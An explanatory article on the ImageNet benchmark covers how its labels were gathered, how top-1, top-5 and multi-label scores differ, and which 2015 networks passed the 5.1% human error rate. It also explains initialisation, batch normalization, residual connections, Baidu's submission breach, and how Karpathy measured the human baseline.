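# ImageNet and human-level object recognition: what the benchmark result shows and what it does not

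## What is ImageNet, and what does its error rate measure?

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began to assemble at Princeton University in the late 2000s. The photographs are sorted into about 21,800 categories, from container ships to breeds of terrier. Researchers use them to train and test programs that recognise objects. From 2010 to 2017 the organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). In 2015 programs recorded a lower error rate on that subset than a trained person had, and since then people have often called object recognition a solved problem.

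"Object recognition" covers more than one task. In image classification, a program only has to name what a photograph shows. In object detection, it has to find every object that belongs to a list of target categories and draw a box around each one, and it loses marks for missing objects and for drawing boxes around nothing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest, also describes an intermediate task, localisation, in which the program names an object and draws a box around one example of it. The contest offered classification from 2010, localisation from 2011, and detection, with 200 categories instead of 1,000, from 2013. The 2015 comparison with a person covers only classification, so it does not show whether a program could find a particular object in a scene, such as a mug in the corner of a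 kitchen.

### From dictionary to photographs

The category names come from WordNet, a database of English in which words with the same meaning share one entry and each entry sits under a more general one. For example, a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), who introduced the collection in *ImageNet*, sent each entry's words to several image search engines. An engine would return at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so besides "whippet" they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, but most were useless because only about one image search result in ten is accurate.

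Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the pictures. Each worker saw the definition of one category, a link to Wikipedia, and a set of candidate pictures, and selected those that contained an object of that category, even if they also contained other things. Several workers judged each picture, and the number depended on the category. When two workers had voted yes and none had voted no, the team could be 97% confident that a picture showed a cat but only 83% confident that it showed a Burmese cat, so it collected more votes for the Burmese cat category.

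Nobody asked the workers what a photograph showed. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, stress that the search query had already fixed the label, and that the workers could only accept or reject it. They did not know what the other categories were. A worker who sees a vehicle on rails or a road under the heading "passenger car" has little reason to object, and in this way a school bus got through as a passenger car, and a feather boa as a quill, to take two cases from Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) in *Are we done with ImageNet?*

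Tsipras and colleagues tested how much the form of the question affects workers' answers. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and asked workers the same yes-or-no question about other plausible labels. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. When the researchers showed the candidate labels side by side and asked for the main object, workers picked far fewer. In the organisers' own quality check, Russakovsky and colleagues inspected 1,500 contest photographs, found 5 errors, and put the precision of the labels at 99.7%. Such a check can confirm that a label fits without ruling out that another fits as well or better. Later audits that compared labels with alternatives found many more mistakes.

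### The contest subset

For the contest, the organisers chose 1,000 WordNet categories, none of which contains another, so "dog" and "husky" could not both be on the list. The list stayed fixed from 2012. It came with 1,281,167 training photographs (between 732 and 1,300 per category), 50,000 for validation (50 per category) and 100,000 for testing (100 per category). Contestants received the validation labels, but the organisers withheld the test labels and scored submissions on their own server. Most research now uses the validation set instead of the test set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, call accuracy on the validation set the most widely reported number in visual recognition.

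Each photograph has exactly one official label because checking for more objects would have taken too much work. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that checking 60,000 photographs for each of 200 objects, one question at a time, would take 80 times the effort of confirming one object in each of 150,000 photographs.

In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. They wanted to test fine-grained categories, meaning ones that look much alike. The older PASCAL VOC contest had a single category for dogs. About four in ten ImageNet categories are animals, many of them closely related, and the other 590 are mostly man-made things.

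### How a network learns to score the categories

The programs that came to dominate the contest are convolutional networks. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, or filters, across the picture, and each filter gives a high output wherever the pixels under it match its pattern, an edge for instance. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before, so that later filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layers combine everything into 1,000 scores, one per category. A function known as softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_{1000}$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

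$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_m}}$$

The numbers in the filters start out random. For each training photograph, the training procedure computes the loss $-\log p_C$, where $p_C$ is the value that the network gives to the official label $C$, and shifts every number in the network a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. It goes through the whole training set many times. The network that won in 2012, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had five convolutional layers and 60 million adjustable numbers.

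A dedicated classifier of this kind can only choose from its list of labels, so it cannot answer "none of these" or "several of these". Training also raises the score of the official label at the expense of all the others, including those for other objects clearly visible in the picture. If a photograph of an office shows a desk and a laptop but is labeled "desk", each training step on it lowers the score for "laptop".

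### Three ways to mark an answer

Suppose there are $N$ test photographs. For photograph $i$, let $C_i$ be the official label and $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ the program's five best guesses, most confident first. The brackets below equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false.

$$\text{top-1 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, c_{i1} \neq C_i \,\right]$$

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, C_i \notin \{c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}\} \,\right]$$

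Accuracy is 1 minus the error. The contest used top-5 error as its main measure, and from 2012 as its only one, because each photograph has only one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program cannot determine which of the two to name, so the organisers allowed five guesses.

Multi-label accuracy, which came later, deals with the same difficulty by changing the answer key. Reviewers first draw up the set $S_i$ of all labels that are correct for photograph $i$, and the program then gets one guess:

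$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, c_{i1} \in S_i \,\right]$$

For example, a photograph might show a desk with a laptop, a mouse and a mug on it, and have the official label "desk". Reviewers would accept desk, laptop, notebook computer, computer keyboard, computer mouse and coffee mug. The table shows how each measure scores four possible answers.

| Five guesses, in order | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
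|---|---|---|---|
| desk, laptop, mouse, mug, notebook | right | right | right |
| laptop, mouse, desk, mug, notebook | wrong | right | right |
| dining table, desk, laptop, mouse, mug | wrong | right | wrong |
| laptop, notebook, mouse, mug, keyboard | wrong | wrong | right |

If these were one program's answers to four such photographs, its top-1 error would be 75%, its top-5 error 25% and its multi-label accuracy 75%. The first answer in the list that starts with "dining table" is wrong, but top-5 error does not count it as a mistake. The list without "desk" names five things that are all in the photograph, yet it is marked wrong on both of the contest's measures. This can happen with real ImageNet pictures. Volkov and colleagues show a desk scene whose only official label is "computer mouse". Their annotators found seven more correct labels, including desk, keyboard, mobile phone, T-shirt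 and window shade.

Scenes like this are common. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation photographs they reviewed. Tsipras and colleagues found several objects in more than a fifth of theirs. Volkov and colleagues drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice at once, and found more than one such object in 33.3% of their photographs. Sometimes the official label does not name the most obvious object. Shankar and colleagues describe a photograph of a wedding party, with a gown, suit and bow tie in the foreground, whose official label is "picket fence". In 650 of the 2,156 photographs with several objects that Tsipras and colleagues examined, most annotators chose something other than the official label as the main object.

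Top-1 error is too strict for photographs that contain several objects. Tsipras and colleagues found that the top-1 accuracy of every network they tried was about ten percentage points lower on these photographs, and that the gap almost disappeared when they accepted the name of any object in the picture.

Top-1 error has a second flaw, which favours the networks. Most pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so several labels are correct. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a program picking at random among the correct labels for each photograph would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Two of the strongest networks of the time scored 71.1%. They had evidently learned cues that don't matter to anyone looking at the picture but indicate which object had been the search term. Top-1 accuracy therefore partly measures how well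 a network predicts how ImageNet's makers found a photograph.

Top-5 error is too lenient where categories look alike. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle: mud turtle, box turtle, loggerhead, leatherback and terrapin. A program that recognises turtles but cannot tell the kinds apart can guess all five and be marked correct every time. Both contest measures also give all mistakes equal weight, so confusing two breeds of terrier counts as much as mistaking a terrier for a container ship. In the early years the organisers also computed a hierarchical error, which grew with the distance between the predicted and correct categories in the WordNet tree. They dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as the other two measures.

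Shankar and colleagues scored 72 networks on top-1, top-5 and multi-label accuracy and found few changes in the ranking. Top-1 error has therefore mostly been good enough for deciding which of two networks is better. But the scores themselves differed a good deal. The typical network's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy. These differences matter when comparing networks with people, because the two may not gain equally from being allowed five guesses.

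Multi-label accuracy is the most sensible of the three measures, but it depends on who decided which labels count as correct. Shankar and colleagues had three of their own team judge every label that any of the 72 networks had proposed, while Beyer and colleagues gave crowd workers up to eight candidate labels at a time and discarded 3,163 photographs for which no label survived. Results based on different sets of labels are not strictly comparable. Scoring rules also vary. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), for example, follows Shankar and colleagues in leaving out problematic photographs and averaging over categories, and it accepts a guess that the reviewers had marked "unclear", such as "seashore" for a stretch of water that might be a lake. A program can also score well by naming whichever object is easiest to recognise, so Volkov and colleagues consider the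 measure permissive and add a stricter test on crops that contain one annotated object each.

### What the test photographs stand for

The training photographs came from ImageNet. The organisers gathered more photographs by the same method for validation and testing, split them at random into the two sets, and set out to remove any that also appeared in the training data. A low error rate shows that a program can handle new photographs from the same source. The test measures the error rate on such photographs very precisely. If a program's true error rate is 5%, the random choice of 100,000 test images will typically shift the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

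The result may not carry over to photographs from elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train a model and those on which people test or use it, such as other cameras, other countries, odd angles, bad light, or a different way of choosing which pictures to keep. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a shift between ImageNet's own training and evaluation images among the dataset's problems. Those two sets still match each other much more closely than the training images match the photographs in most uses outside a laboratory. Shankar and colleagues suspect that this close match favours the machine in comparisons with people, who have not trained on one particular collection of photographs.

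## When did machines match or beat people at classifying images?

Programs caught up with people on some narrower image tasks before they did so on ImageNet. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) published the first ImageNet result better than a trained person's 5.1% top-5 error. They wrote that convolutional networks had already roughly matched or beaten people at recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. The human scores for these three tasks vary a good deal in quality.

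### Digits, traffic signs, faces and tiny pictures

The digit test is MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of single handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. In 2012 Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss institute IDSIA averaged the outputs of many convolutional networks and got 0.23% of the test digits wrong. Researchers usually quote a human error rate of 0.2%. The program therefore made 23 mistakes where a person would make about 20, so the team's description, "near-human", is fair. But the human rate is a weak estimate from the 1990s, and people repeat it with little detail about who read how many digits.

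The traffic-sign comparison is much better documented. In 2011 Johannes Stallkamp and colleagues ran a contest on more than 50,000 photographs of German road signs of 43 kinds. The IDSIA team's program won, classifying 99.46% of the test photographs correctly. The organisers also divided the test set among 32 people, about 400 photographs each, and their average score was 98.84%. The best individual they found got 99.22%. The program made fewer than half as many mistakes as the average person and about two-thirds as many as the best one. Road signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, so the difficulty was mostly in reading small, dark or blurred photographs.

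Labeled Faces in the Wild tests the ability to tell whether two photographs show the same person. In 2014 Yaniv Taigman and colleagues at Facebook reported that their program DeepFace scored 97.35%, just short of a human score of 97.53%. The human score came from an experiment published in 2009 by Neeraj Kumar and colleagues, who showed each of 6,000 pairs to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and pooled the answers. That score was for photographs cropped tightly around the face. The workers scored 99.20% on uncropped photographs, and still scored 94.27% when the face was covered, evidently by using hair, clothes and surroundings. Later in 2014 a program from the Chinese University of Hong Kong scored 99.15%, which is above the human score for cropped photographs but slightly below the one for uncropped photographs.

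CIFAR-10 has ten categories, such as frog and truck, and its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. In 2011 Andrej Karpathy, then a student, sorted 400 of them by hand with an error rate of about 6%. With so few images, chance could easily have moved that figure by two percentage points either way. In late 2015 a 110-layer network by He's team had an error rate of 6.43% in the best of five training runs and 6.61% on average, too close to Karpathy's result to show which was better. Programs have since reached error rates below 1% and are now clearly ahead of people, but it is unclear exactly when they passed them.

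### The ImageNet record

ImageNet's record is easier to follow because the organisers scored entries on their own server. The table lists top-5 errors on the test photographs for programs trained only on the contest's training data.

| Date | Program | Top-5 error | Contest entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | winner, with hand-designed features | 28.2% | yes |
| 2011 | winner, with hand-designed features | 25.8% | yes |
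| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% | yes |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | yes |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | yes |
| February 2015 | PReLU-nets (Microsoft) | 4.94% | no |
| February 2015 | BN-Inception (Google) | 4.82% | no |
| May 2015 | Deep Image (Baidu) | 4.58%, after a breach of the rules | no |
| December 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | yes |
| 2017 | SENet, winner of the last contest | 2.25% | yes |

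The earliest winners relied on features that researchers designed by hand, such as summaries of the edge directions in small patches of the picture. AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, learned its filters from the photographs instead. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, no better than the previous year's winner. Russakovsky and colleagues report that by 2014 all the top teams relied heavily on convolutional networks.

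The first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, partly to remove ones like "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline, and added more dog breeds in 2012, after which the list stayed fixed. The fall from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014 was therefore measured on the same categories, and it is far too large to be luck. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the test photographs, with repeats allowed, and recalculated each program's error. In 99.9% of samples, GoogLeNet's error was between 6.40% and 6.92% and the 2014 runner-up's was between 7.05% and 7.60%, so even those two ranges do not overlap.

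The improvements in 2015 were smaller. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.82% in the same month as Microsoft's 4.94%, but the choice of test photographs could account for a difference of 0.12 percentage points. Both results are just below the human error rate of 5.1%, which was estimated from one person labeling 1,500 photographs.

Many later accounts credit the wrong network with being the first to beat the human figure. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely with an AI model, names ResNet. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) also cites the ResNet paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), for the crossing. That paper is easy to confuse with the February one because the same four people wrote both in 2015. The February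 results also fell between two contests, so a list of yearly winners goes from 6.7% error straight to 3.57%. ImageNet (2015) announced the results of that year's contest on 10 December, ten months after the February results.

ResNet does have a claim to a different first. None of the early 2015 results below 5.1% came from one network on its own. Each team trained several networks, ran them on many crops of the photograph, and averaged the scores. For Google's entry, Ioffe and Szegedy give the effect of each step on the validation photographs:

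- one network, one crop: 7.82%
- one network, 144 crops: 5.82%
- six networks, 144 crops each: 4.9%

The result that beat the human figure of 5.1% averaged 864 passes for each photograph. Microsoft's best single network in February had an error of 5.71% on the validation set, even after averaging over many views of each photograph. The 101-layer and 152-layer ResNets, with errors of 4.60% and 4.49%, were the first single networks in this record to get below the human figure. AI Impacts gives the 4.49%, rounded to 4.5%, as the error rate at which machines passed people.

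### What Microsoft's team concluded in February

The subtitle of the February paper is *Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*, but He and colleagues write that the result on this dataset does not show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They say machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday categories, like the 20 in the PASCAL VOC contest, in cases that people find trivial.

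The researchers' breakdown by category supports the caution. The program got every test photograph right in 113 of the 1,000 categories when allowed five guesses per photograph. It did worst on "letter opener" (49% of photographs missed), "spotlight" (38%) and "restaurant" (36%). The researchers attributed these failures to photographs with several objects, small objects, and categories whose members look very different from one another. For instance, understanding the scene helps in recognising a spotlight in a photograph of a stage, but the program guessed "acoustic guitar", "stage" and "microphone". It did well on things few people can name, such as a coucal (a bird), a komondor (a dog) and a yellow lady's slipper (an orchid). Most people would say bird, dog and flower, which count as wrong on ImageNet.

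The two other teams that passed 5.1% that spring were less cautious. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that they had exceeded the accuracy of human raters. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) began *Deep Image* by comparing their field's progress with Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov.

### How the starting weights keep a signal alive

By 2014, researchers knew that deeper networks tended to do better, but very deep ones were hard to train. Three methods from 2015 addressed different parts of this problem.

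One of them concerns the random numbers used to start training. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum $y = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n$ of $n$ outputs from the layer before. It then applies a rectifier, which passes on $y$ if it is positive and 0 if it is not. The weights $w$ start as random numbers centred on zero, and researchers have to choose how widely to spread them.

He and colleagues worked out what the spread does to the signal. Spread is measured here by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the weights are independent of one another and of the inputs, the variance of a sum in layer $l$ is

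$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l] = n_l \,\mathrm{Var}[w_l]\; E[x_l^2]$$

where $E[x_l^2]$ is the average of the squared inputs. Those inputs have just been through a rectifier. The sums in the layer before lie symmetrically around zero, and the rectifier wipes out the negative half, so $E[x_l^2]$ is half of $\mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}]$. This gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_l \,\mathrm{Var}[w_l] \cdot \mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}]$$

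Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by $\tfrac{1}{2} n_l \mathrm{Var}[w_l]$, and the factors of all the layers multiply together. If the typical size of the signal halves in each layer, after 20 layers it is about a millionth of what it was, and the network's output hardly depends on the photograph. If it doubles in each layer, it grows a millionfold and goes outside the range of numbers the computer can handle. The corrections that training sends back from the last layer to the first are multiplied in the same way, so they also explode or vanish, and when they vanish the early filters stop learning.

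The remedy is to make each factor equal to 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n_l \,\mathrm{Var}[w_l] = 1$$

The initial weights of layer $l$ should therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n_l}$. For example, a filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in the outputs of 256 earlier filters has 2,304 inputs, so its initial weights should have a standard deviation of about 0.03.

The usual practice had been to draw the starting weights of every layer with a standard deviation of 0.01. He and colleagues calculated that, in a ten-convolutional-layer network from an Oxford group, this makes the training correction that reaches the second layer about 17,000 times too small, which may explain why the Oxford group had trouble training it. An older rule by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio adjusted the spread to the number of inputs but ignored the rectifier, so the signal lost half its variance in every layer.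 In the team's experiments, a 22-layer network learned with either rule, though more slowly at first with the older one. A 30-layer network learned only with the new rule.

The February paper's other idea was a rectifier that multiplies negative sums by a small learned number instead of setting them to zero. On one large network, it lowered the top-5 error from 6.51% to 6.28%, a modest improvement that was smaller than the gains from using wider networks and averaging six of them.

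### Batch normalization

Good starting weights control the size of a network's signals only at the start of training. As training changes the early layers, the later layers receive inputs with a different mean and spread and must readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed slow training to this and added a step that resets the mean and spread throughout training.

A network trains on small batches of photographs, 32 at a time in their experiments. For each filter, batch normalization takes the outputs $x$ over the whole batch and over all positions in the pictures. It computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and rescales:

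$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a filter's outputs in a toy batch are 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the variance is 2, so the rescaled values are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its weights, so it can give the outputs a different mean and spread if that works better. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead of each batch's mean and variance, so that its answer for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

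The method also makes a layer insensitive to the overall size of its weights, since multiplying them all by ten changes nothing after the rescaling. This allows much larger training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy tested it on a variant of GoogLeNet:

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% top-1 accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| with batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
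| and steps 5 times larger | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| and steps 30 times larger | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Even the fivefold increase in learning rate made the original network's weights grow too large for the computer to store. The last two rows also include some smaller changes to the training procedure, so batch normalization alone cut training time by slightly more than half, and the fourteenfold speed-up came from all the changes together. The evidence that batch normalization works by reducing shifts in each layer's inputs is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up. Ioffe and Szegedy showed that the inputs do shift less in a small network trained on digits, but they left the method's precise effect on the corrections passed backwards through the network for further study.

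### Residual connections

With both methods, very deep networks did train, but they were less accurate than shallower ones. The 30-layer network from February had a top-5 error of 16.6%, against 13.3% for a 14-layer one. In December He and colleagues compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, each with batch normalization and the new starting weights. The top-1 error was 27.9% for the 18-layer network and 28.5% for the 34-layer one.

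The 34-layer network also did worse than the 18-layer one on the training photographs, so the cause was not overfitting, in which a network fits its training photographs too closely and does badly on new ones. This is odd, because a deeper network can always do at least as well as a shallower one. If 18 of its layers copy the shallower network and the other 16 pass their input through unchanged, the two networks give the same results. The training procedure failed to find this solution or one as good.

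The team's answer was to make "pass the input through unchanged" the easy option. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added a connection that carries the block's input $x$ around the block and adds it to the output:

$$\text{output} = F(x) + x$$

The layers in the block compute $F(x)$. If a block should pass its input $x$ through unchanged, it only has to push $F(x)$ to zero, whereas without the added connection it would have to learn weights that reproduce $x$ exactly. More generally, each block learns a correction to its input, called the "residual", rather than a whole new signal. The connection adds no weights to train.

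With residual connections, the result reversed. A 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. Error kept falling as depth increased to 152 layers. Because its blocks were designed more efficiently, the 152-layer network needed only 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 19.6 billion for the Oxford group's 19-layer network. Six networks of different depths together achieved the winning top-5 error of 3.57%.

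Adding layers eventually stops helping, at least on small datasets. The team also trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10, and it got fewer than 0.1% of the training pictures wrong. Its test error was 7.93%, worse than the 110-layer network's, and this time the researchers did attribute the worse result to overfitting.

Textbooks often explain residual connections as a cure for vanishing corrections, but He and colleagues thought vanishing corrections were unlikely to be why their deep plain networks trained poorly. Residual connections do help corrections survive. The derivative of $F(x) + x$ is the derivative of $F$ plus 1 (or, for many numbers at once, plus the identity matrix), so part of every correction passes through each block undiminished. In Birchfield's 30-layer toy network, the correction at the first layer is about $10^{-19}$ times the one at the last layer without the added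 connections, and the two are about equal with them. But the toy network has no batch normalization, and instead of the rectifier it uses an older kind of unit that shrinks corrections at every layer. The plain networks that He and colleagues tested had both rectifiers and batch normalization, and their measured corrections were healthy. Training three times as long did not remove the problem either. The researchers guessed that deep plain networks may simply learn extremely slowly, and left the reason open.

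### Baidu and the test server

The Chinese company Baidu briefly held the record between Google's result and ResNet, reporting a top-5 error of 4.58% in May 2015. Wu and colleagues described their approach as "brute force". They built a computer with 144 graphics processors and trained unusually large networks on photographs of up to 512 by 512 pixels, about twice the usual width and height. They also enlarged the training set with altered copies of the photographs that had colour casts, dark corners or lens distortion.

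The organisers allowed each team two submissions a week to the test server, or about 48 between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. ImageNet (2015) announced on 2 June that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in that period, including more than 40 times in five days in March. According to *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015), a news report, the organisers asked the team to stay away for a year and said that comparing its results with other competitors' would be unfair. Baidu apologised for what it called a mistake. AIwire (2015) reported that the company dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who denied breaking any rules.

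The limit exists because a test set loses its value when people can consult it freely. Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai had won in 2013, said in a comment reproduced in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) that someone who knows the test set can adjust a model's settings to suit it. A team can do this using only its scores, without seeing the labels.

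A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a team submits 200 versions of a network, each with a true error rate of exactly 5%. On 100,000 photographs, chance alone scatters the scores with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.0007$$

or 0.07 percentage points. If the versions made their mistakes independently of one another, the best of the 200 would score about 4.81% on average, and the team would report an improvement that does not exist. With the 48 submissions that the rules allowed, the best would still score about 4.85%. Real versions of a network share most of their mistakes, so pure luck yields less than this. On the other hand, a team that keeps whichever changes raised the last score, and builds the next version on them, can gain more than luck gives, because some of those changes suit only these particular photographs.

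Gains of this size mattered in 2015, when Baidu's error was 0.24 points below Google's and Google's was 0.28 points below the human figure. They would not have mattered between 2012 and 2014, when the error fell by several points a year. How much the extra submissions lowered Baidu's error is unknown, but this does not affect the date when machines passed the human figure, because Baidu's result was not the first to do so.

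### Since the last contest

After the contest ended in 2017, researchers mostly reported top-1 accuracy on the validation photographs, which anyone can test on as often as they like. The 152-layer ResNet had reached 80.6% by this measure in 2015. OpenCodePapers, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Meta Pseudo Labels, a Google model, at 90.2% in March 2020 and another Google model, CoCa, at 91.0% in May 2022.

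Scores have barely risen since then. On the same list, MAWS, a model from March 2023, scores 90.1%, and AIMv2, from November 2024, scores 89.5%. OmniVec reported 92.4% in 2023, but its successor, OmniVec2, is listed at 89.3%. Larger models no longer score much higher either. MAWS has 6.5 billion adjustable numbers, but it scores only 0.1 points higher than a version of Meta Pseudo Labels with 390 million. AI Index (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford University, had already noted that scores were starting to flatten on some of the largest vision benchmarks, and called for harder ones.

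Many of these models also trained on far more than the contest's 1.28 million photographs, for example on the full ImageNet collection or on JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million images, so their scores are not directly comparable with the contest's results. Top-5 error has little room left to fall. Florence, a model from late 2021, has a top-5 accuracy of 99.02% on the validation set, an error of about 1%. The remaining top-1 error is larger, at 9%, but it includes photographs with several correct labels or a wrong official label.

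## How was the human error rate measured?

The human error rate of 5.1% is the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, who was then a doctoral student in the Stanford laboratory that ran the contest. When GoogLeNet won in 2014 with an error of 6.7%, he wanted to know how a person would do on the same photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues, including Karpathy, reported the result in their account of the contest, and he described the work behind it in a blog post, *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014).

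The official labels also came from people, but those workers only accepted or rejected one suggested category per photograph, while Karpathy had to choose among all 1,000. It takes much less knowledge to agree that a dog might be a kelpie (an Australian sheepdog) than to pick that breed out of 120.

### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

Karpathy built a web page that showed a photograph on the left and the 1,000 categories on the right, each with 13 sample pictures from the training set. The list followed the order of the WordNet tree, which grouped related categories such as motor vehicles, and the user could also search it by typing. The user clicked on five categories for each photograph, the most the contest allowed.

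Andrej Karpathy first considered giving the task to Mechanical Turk workers or paid undergraduates. He then organised a labelling session for people in his laboratory who had worked with the ImageNet categories for a while, but the task was too hard even for them. Next, he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100. People still overlooked categories, and their error rates were as high as 13 to 15%.

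Andrej Karpathy ended up labelling the photographs himself. He practised on 500 validation photographs, then labelled 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute. Many took only a moment, but a dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes of scrolling and comparing. He said he enjoyed only the first 200 or so. A second annotator practised on 100 photographs and labelled 258.

| | Karpathy | Second annotator |
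|---|---|---|
| Practice photographs | 500 | 100 |
| Test photographs | 1,500 | 258 |
| Person and GoogLeNet both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same photographs | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Karpathy had a lower error rate than the best network of 2014, but the second annotator's was much higher than the network's. About half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

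Russakovsky and colleagues tested Karpathy's lead as if he and GoogLeNet had labelled separate samples. They got a p-value of 0.022, meaning that if the two were equally good, a lead at least this large would turn up by chance about 2% of the time. But Karpathy and GoogLeNet labelled the same photographs, so a better test uses only the 118 that only one of them got right. Karpathy was right on 72 of those. If the two were equally good, he would do at least that well about 1% of the time, the same chance as getting at least 72 heads in 118 coin tosses, so his lead was very probably real.

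Both annotators labelled 204 of the same photographs. Both were right on 174, only Karpathy on 19, only the second annotator on 6, and neither on 5. If a photograph counts as right whenever at least one of them got it, the error falls to 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues call this an "optimistic" human classifier. It is very optimistic, because a real pair would have to decide whom to believe each time they disagreed, whereas this rule picks the right answer whenever either of them has it. It also allows the pair up to ten guesses per photograph, while GoogLeNet had five. The figure is based on only five mistakes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

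### How precise is 5.1%?

With another random draw of 1,500 photographs, Karpathy would have scored a little better or worse. The standard error of his score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1{,}500}} \approx 0.0057$$

or 0.57 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 5.1% ± 1.1, or about 4.0% to 6.2%.

Microsoft's 4.94% from February 2015 is well inside this interval, as are Google's 4.82% and Baidu's 4.58%. The first "superhuman" result therefore did not show that the network was better than Karpathy, because 1,500 photographs were too few to detect such a small difference. To separate 4.94% from 5.1% reliably, he would have had to label roughly 100,000 photographs, the size of the whole test set, which would take about 1,700 hours at a minute each. ResNet's 3.57% in December 2015 is below the interval, so it is safe to say that ResNet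 beat him at this test.

The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of photographs, not for differences between people. The difference between the two annotators was much larger, with the second annotator's error rate more than twice Karpathy's. Still, people soon treated Karpathy's error rate as the rate for humans in general. Birchfield's 2026 textbook gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human", and Karpathy writes on his website that people jokingly call him the reference human for ImageNet.

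### Human mistakes and machine mistakes

Russakovsky and colleagues also inspected Karpathy's 76 mistakes and GoogLeNet's 102, and estimated their causes. The table lists the main causes. A dash means they did not count that cause for GoogLeNet.

| Cause | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related categories, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Did not think of the right category | 18 | – |
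| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| The 13 samples did not show how much a category varies | 4 | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Filter that changes colours or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other depiction | 0 | 6 |

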